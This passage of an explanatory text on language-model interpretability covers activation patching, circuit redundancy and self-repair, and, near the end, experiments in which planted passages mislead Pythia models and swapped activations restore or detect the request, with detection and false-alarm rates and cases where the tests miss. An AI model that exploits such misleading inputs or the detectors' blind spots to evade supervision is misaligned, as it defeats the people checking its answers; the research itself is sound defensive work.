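| Run Bob's story with Alice's question, without a swap | *Paris*, with similar activity in the upper layers | The swap produces *Paris* in an unusual way |

The first run should reproduce the original logits apart from rounding errors. Laubrock made a similar check by combining the two versions at the very bottom or top of the network, where the result should match one of them. In 15 of 16 cases, d′ differed by at most 0.05.

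All the prompts in Variengien and Winsor's experiment with the checked prompt ask for the city, so the experiment includes a version of the second run. Without a misleading passage, swaps in either direction changed 2% to 4% of answers, except for the 13% already mentioned for Pythia-410m. So a state from another story can occasionally disrupt the smaller model even when the questions match.

This run also helps measure how much the conflict between the two questions lowers the probability of the correct answer. Suppose a model normally gives the correct answer a probability of 0.85, a swap with the same question lowers this to 0.80, and a swap with a different question gives the newly requested answer a probability of 0.69. Then about 0.05 of the loss comes from using a state from another story, and the remaining 0.11 comes from the change of question. This assumes that both questions are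 equally easy, which was not true of names and seasons in Pythia-2.8b.

Inserting a state from the weather report tests whether the upper layers need a request at all. At L2, this state should remove Bob's question without supplying another one. If the model still answered *Paris*, then getting *Paris* after the real swap would be little evidence that Alice's question had produced the answer.

Random components are a useful control only if they are comparable to the selected ones. Random heads from other layers, for example, might be unable to affect the answer. Laubrock tried to make the controls comparable when moving states along a chosen direction. Half of the 100 random directions lay within the main directions in which the model's states naturally vary, and the other half came from differences between randomly divided groups of texts. One set of runs used steps of equal length, and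 another scaled the steps to the natural variation along each direction. Swapping the whole last-token state doesn't need this control because no heads or directions are selected.

An experimenter also has to decide how closely the swapped run must match the run on the reference prompt. One standard could be the difference between runs on two natural prompts that tell the same story and ask the same question in different words. If the swapped run differed from the reference run by no more than that, there would be little reason to think that the upper layers were working abnormally. ORION's story tasks already have three phrasings of every question, so this comparison would need no new prompts.

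## When more than one mechanism can produce the answer

The result of a swap can mislead when the model has two ways of reaching the same answer, even if the upper layers still work normally. Suppose two attention heads both copy *Paris* from Bob's story to the last position, and either could do it alone. Overwriting one doesn't change the answer, so an experimenter who tests the heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

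### What makes an activation sufficient or necessary

An activation is sufficient for an answer if inserting it makes the model give that answer in a run that would otherwise give a different one. It is necessary if overwriting it in a run that gives the answer stops the model from giving that answer. Both claims hold only for the prompts tested, because everything the experimenter leaves unchanged still contributes to the answer.

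An experimenter can test sufficiency by copying an activation from a good run into a spoiled one, and necessity by copying in the opposite direction. Heimersheim and Nanda call these methods denoising and noising, and stress that they are not mirror images. Zhang and Nanda's earlier comparison of methods tested only denoising and left noising to future work.

Request-patching gives some evidence of both sufficiency and necessity. If the output becomes *Paris* after a swap at L2, Alice's last-token state is sufficient to produce *Paris* when the earlier positions hold Bob's story. If the output is no longer *Bob*, the original state was necessary for *Bob*, at least when the state that replaces it holds a different question. The model might have a backup mechanism that processes Bob's question again, but only when the last position holds no question. Alice's question would then keep the backup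 from starting, so the control run with a state from a weather report is a better test of necessity.

### Two routes joined by OR or by AND

In a simple example, two components, x and y, feed a third, z, and only z affects the answer directly. Each component is 1 if it carries the signal for *Paris* and 0 if it doesn't. Both x and y are 1 in the good run and 0 in the spoiled run. With an OR connection, z is 1 if at least one input is 1, and with an AND connection, z is 1 only if both are.

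| Experiment | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Restore x in the spoiled run (x = 1, y = 0) | z = 1, *Paris* returns | z = 0, no change |
| Spoil x in the good run (x = 0, y = 1) | z = 1, no change | z = 0, *Paris* is lost |

If either x or y is enough to produce the answer (OR), spoiling one leaves the other to produce it, so an experimenter who only spoils single components overlooks both. Restoring single components reveals these inputs, but it overlooks both x and y when the answer needs them together (AND), because restoring one is not enough.

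Answering a question about a story involves an AND, because the answer is *Paris* only if the question asks about the city and the story is about Bob. If the spoiled run had Alice's story and a question about the character, restoring only the request would give *London*. Request-patching can produce *Paris* because the target prompt already contains Bob's story.

An activation may carry relevant information even if swapping it leaves the output unchanged. In the AND column, restoring x has no effect, although x carries half of what z needs. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts, is therefore wrong to give the rule that an unchanged output means the relevant information was "encoded elsewhere".

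Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate another difference with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with *Prize*. An attention head copies *Nobel* to the position of *Peace*, where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of *Prize*. If the spoiled prompt consists of random words, spoiling shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are necessary. Restoring identifies only the neuron, which is sufficient because its stored value comes from a run that contained both words.

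The last-token state at L2 is similar, since it carries the results of everything the lower layers did with Alice's question. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, a successful restoration identifies only a cross-section of the circuit.

### Testing in both directions

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that redundant causes, though rare in everyday life, are very common in neural networks. Methods that remove one component at a time therefore probably miss more than researchers expect, because some components show an effect only after another has been removed. Testing combinations of components would reveal these effects, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and testing every pair would still miss a set of three interchangeable heads.

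More recent advice is to use both directions and compare the results. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify the connections between components as follows:

- **AND:** spoiling finds the connection but restoring doesn't.
- **OR:** restoring finds the connection but spoiling doesn't.
- **ADDER:** both find it, because each input contributes its own share to a sum.

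OR connections reportedly tend to link backup routes for the same function, while AND connections often join routes with different functions that the model needs together. The classification works only if the two searches are equally sensitive. If one has a stricter cutoff, it will miss some ADDER connections, which will then be misclassified as AND or OR.

### Self-repair

In the OR example, y does the same thing whether or not x is working. In a language model, however, later components may change what they do after a disturbance, which researchers call self-repair. They first noticed it in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about John and Mary, when they disabled the heads that copy the correct name and other heads began to copy it.

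McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured how much each layer's output directly added to the answer's logit, then replaced that output with one from another prompt and measured how far the logit fell. Without self-repair, the fall should have been at least as large as the direct contribution, because the replacement could also disrupt later components. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller.

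Two reactions made up for part of the loss. A later attention layer contributed more than usual, and late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the leading answer lowered it less. Variengien and Winsor's conjecture that late MLPs detect a conflict draws on the earlier finding about these MLPs. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, the two reactions restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that normally adds 1 to the logit would seem to add only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding from a small effect that a component is unimportant.

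Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text, using up to a million tokens of training data and several families of models. They define:

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens, later components more than made up for the loss, so removing the head improved the prediction.

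Part of the effect requires no other component to react. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head that contributes strongly usually shortens the vector, which makes S smaller and all remaining contributions larger. If S′ is the new value:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

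If the original logit is 10, the head adds 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. A 2% change in scale therefore offsets almost two fifths of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they treat this figure as a rough indication.

They also traced some of the repair to individual MLP neurons that normally counteract a head's output and do so less when that output is removed. Different neurons do this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

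*Copy Suppression* (2023) distinguishes two ways that other heads react when the copying heads are disabled in the sentences about John and Mary. Two heads that normally lower the copied name's logit lower it less, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair. In a normal run, the copying heads also cause the backup heads to attend less to the name, so disabling the copying heads lets the backup heads attend to it and promote it.

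Self-repair makes a failed swap harder to interpret than a successful one. If a swap produces *Paris*, any self-repair was too weak to prevent it. But if the model still answers *Bob*, the swapped activation may have held the request while later components compensated for the change.

Replacing the whole last-token state removes everything that the lower layers wrote at the last position, so later components can recover the original request only from earlier positions. Replacing one head's output leaves them more ways to recover it. Path patching, which Variengien and Winsor used on Pythia-2.8b, keeps this recovery from affecting measurements of direct effects by holding the later components' outputs fixed.

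### A possible explanation for the failure on induction

Request-patching mostly fails in large models on the induction task, in which the prompt repeats the first string of a pair and the model must supply the second. To do this, some heads can carry the repeated string to the last position, and others, called induction heads, can then find its earlier occurrence and copy what followed.

Each step is simple enough for a single layer. Variengien and Winsor suggest that large models, which have many heads in each layer, perform both steps several times in parallel. The heads that carry the string and the induction heads would then be in overlapping layers, so no layer would separate processing the request from carrying it out.

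A swap could fail if a model had two copies of the mechanism. For example, copy 1 might bring the string to the last position at layer 6 and find the answer at layer 10, while copy 2 does the same at layers 12 and 16. Each copy would use only the string it fetched.

| Swap after layer | Copy 1 supports | Copy 2 supports |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | R2(C2) | R2(C2) |
| 8 | R1(C2) | R2(C2) |
| 11 | R1(C1) | R2(C2) |
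| 14 | R1(C1) | R1(C2) |
| 18 | R1(C1) | R1(C1) |

If the model had only copy 1, a swap after layer 8 would show ordinary request-patching. With both copies, copy 2 later fetches the target's string from the prompt and supports the target's own answer. No swap makes both copies support R1(C2).

Variengien and Winsor offer this as a hypothesis and report no experiment on it. Rushing and Nanda mention that, anecdotally, induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. This is compatible with parallel copies if all the copies are active in every run and their contributions add up, as in an ADDER, because no copy would need to compensate for another.

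Another possible explanation is that the tokens of the repeated string find the earlier occurrence themselves and pass only its location to the last position, as the binding heads in Qwen3-VL did with the panels of an image. A swapped location would then point to the wrong pair in the target's list.

Three experiments could help decide between these explanations:

- **Track more answers.** After each swap, measure the logits of all the strings that could follow. Parallel copies should raise two of the three usual answers together at intermediate layers. A swapped location should favour the string that occupies the source answer's place in the target's list.
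- **Block the second copy.** Swap the last-token state and prevent the last position from attending to the target's repeated string in all later layers. If a later copy normally fetches that string, R1(C2) should now appear at some depth.
- **Swap the queries.** Replace the queries of all the induction heads at the last position, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did with filter heads. If there are parallel copies, swapping them all should produce R1(C2), while swapping only one group should give a divided result.

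Running the same experiments on a small model in which request-patching works on induction would provide a useful comparison.

### Several routes to the same fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, provide direct evidence of redundancy in another task. They studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and asked which layers have to process the name before the model can answer *German*. Their method searches for a minimal route, meaning a set of layers from which none can be removed without losing the answer:

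1. Find the earliest layer after which the states at the name's tokens can stay frozen in all later layers without changing the answer.
2. Starting from the name's embedding, jump over as many layers as possible while the model still answers *German*. In the skipped layers, use the states from a prompt about another person, such as Bill Gates, so that these layers cannot supply the right fact.
3. Repeat from the layer reached until the name needs no more processing.
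4. Search again, this time allowing the route to end at a later layer than the one found in step 1.

They did this with LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, testing each model on 2,000 prompts it had answered correctly. The route lengths below are averages and include the embedding.

| Measure | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Length of the main route | 5.9 | 8.0 |
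| Average layer after which the name can stay frozen | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Prompts with a different alternative route | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Length of the alternative route | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer at which the alternative route ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Hochman and colleagues also joined the early part of a main route to the late part of its alternative route. At least one such combination worked for 35.4% of the prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen. The layers' roles are therefore partly interchangeable, although one layer in one route may correspond to several in the other.

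An alternative route counts as different even if it shares some layers with the main one, so the figures of about 80% do not mean the two routes are fully separate. But the search tries only some of the possible combinations and probably misses others that work.

The depth of the alternative routes also depends on the method. When the researchers held the name's state constant in skipped layers instead of inserting another person's, the routes ended on average at layer 17.7 in LLaMA and 20.9 in Qwen.

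Under these interventions, either route can produce the answer without the other. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model might never use the deeper routes in an ordinary run, and that these routes could be left over from training. They suggest that this redundancy explains why the best place to edit a fact often differs from where tracing locates it. Recalling a fact takes several transformations of the name, and an edit may succeed at any necessary one.

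In ORION's terms, these routes process the context, because the request applies to the name. They make it more plausible that a model with 8 billion parameters has the capacity for the duplication that Variengien and Winsor suspect on induction tasks, though they do not show that a model also carries its request along parallel routes.

### Restoring the request after a misleading passage

A competing mechanism can also come from the prompt. In a side experiment, Variengien and Winsor added a passage that led the model to name a planted city. The model did so until they swapped in the last-token state from the checked, or "trusted", prompt. They used one passage that misled Pythia-410m, another that misled Pythia-12b, and a control passage that neither model followed. The table gives the full results as percent accuracy.

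| Model | Swap | No added text | Passage for Pythia-410m | Passage for Pythia-12b | Control passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | No | 97 | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| Pythia-410m | Yes | 100 | 70.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Pythia-12b | No | 100 | 90.5 | 15.5 | 100 |
| Pythia-12b | Yes | 98 | 89.5 | 97.5 | 98.5 |

With the trusted state swapped in, Pythia-12b almost always found the right city, so the earlier positions still held the necessary information about the story. The passage had mainly changed the request represented at the last position. The passage designed for the smaller model had misled Pythia-12b in only about a tenth of cases, and the swap did not help with that passage.

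This method doesn't require anyone to know the right answers to the other prompts. Variengien and Winsor hope it could help people supervise models on tasks too numerous or too difficult to check individually. They describe it as only a partial safeguard, because the swap replaces the request but cannot ensure the model has processed the context correctly. It also works only for single-token answers. A summary or a translation would require the request to stay in place over many steps.

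### Detecting that a model has been misled

The same swaps can serve as a warning. If an untrusted prompt leads the model to form the normal request, exchanging its last-token state with the trusted one should make no difference. Variengien and Winsor therefore use two tests:

- **Test A** inserts the trusted state into the untrusted prompt and checks whether the answer to the untrusted prompt changes.
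- **Test B** inserts the untrusted state into the trusted prompt and checks whether the answer to the trusted prompt changes.

They ran both tests with a planted city that differed from the story's city and with one that matched it. The results for Pythia-12b show how often each test gave a warning:

| Added text | Planted city | Test A | Test B | Either test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2% | 4% | 6% |
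| Control passage | Wrong | 1.5% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Misleading passage | Wrong | 85.5% | 81.5% | 94% |
| Control passage | Right | 0% | 21% | 21% |
| Misleading passage | Right | 14% | 29% | 36% |

When the planted city is wrong, the two tests together detect 94% of the misleading passages and raise false alarms on 6% of prompts without added text. If misleading passages were rare, most warnings would be false. For example, if 10 of 1,000 prompts contained one, the tests would give about 9 correct warnings and 59 false ones. For Pythia-410m, the false-alarm rate is 16%. Variengien and Winsor suggest combining results from several trusted prompts to make the tests more reliable.

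Test A will almost always fail when the planted city is the right answer, because the model gives the same answer whether it copies the city from the passage or finds it in the story. The test fails more often when the swap works better. In the 14% of cases that still produced a warning, the model must have answered wrongly either before or after the swap.

Test B doesn't have this weakness. The trusted prompt contains no planted city, so a state that made the model copy one should usually disrupt its answer there. Yet the warning rate for Pythia-12b falls from 81.5% to 29%, not far above the 21% for the control passage. In Pythia-410m, the passage that had reduced accuracy to zero sets off test B in only 6% of cases when the planted city is right, compared with 13% for prompts with no added text.

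Whether these results count as failures of test B depends on what the model was doing. Variengien and Winsor assumed that the passage that determines the answer when the two cities differ also does so when they agree, but they acknowledge that the results cast doubt on this assumption. If the model normally answers from the story when the cities agree, test B correctly gives no warning. In a forum post, Variengien calls the low detection rate surprising and suggests it as a manageable problem for future work.

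Blocking attention could help show which mention of the city the model used. An experimenter could prevent the last position from attending to the city's name in the added passage, then in the story, and then in both. If blocking the mention in the passage alone removed the answer, the model would have depended on that mention. If the answer disappeared only when both were blocked, either mention would be sufficient, and the experimenter would have to examine the undisturbed run to see which one the model used.
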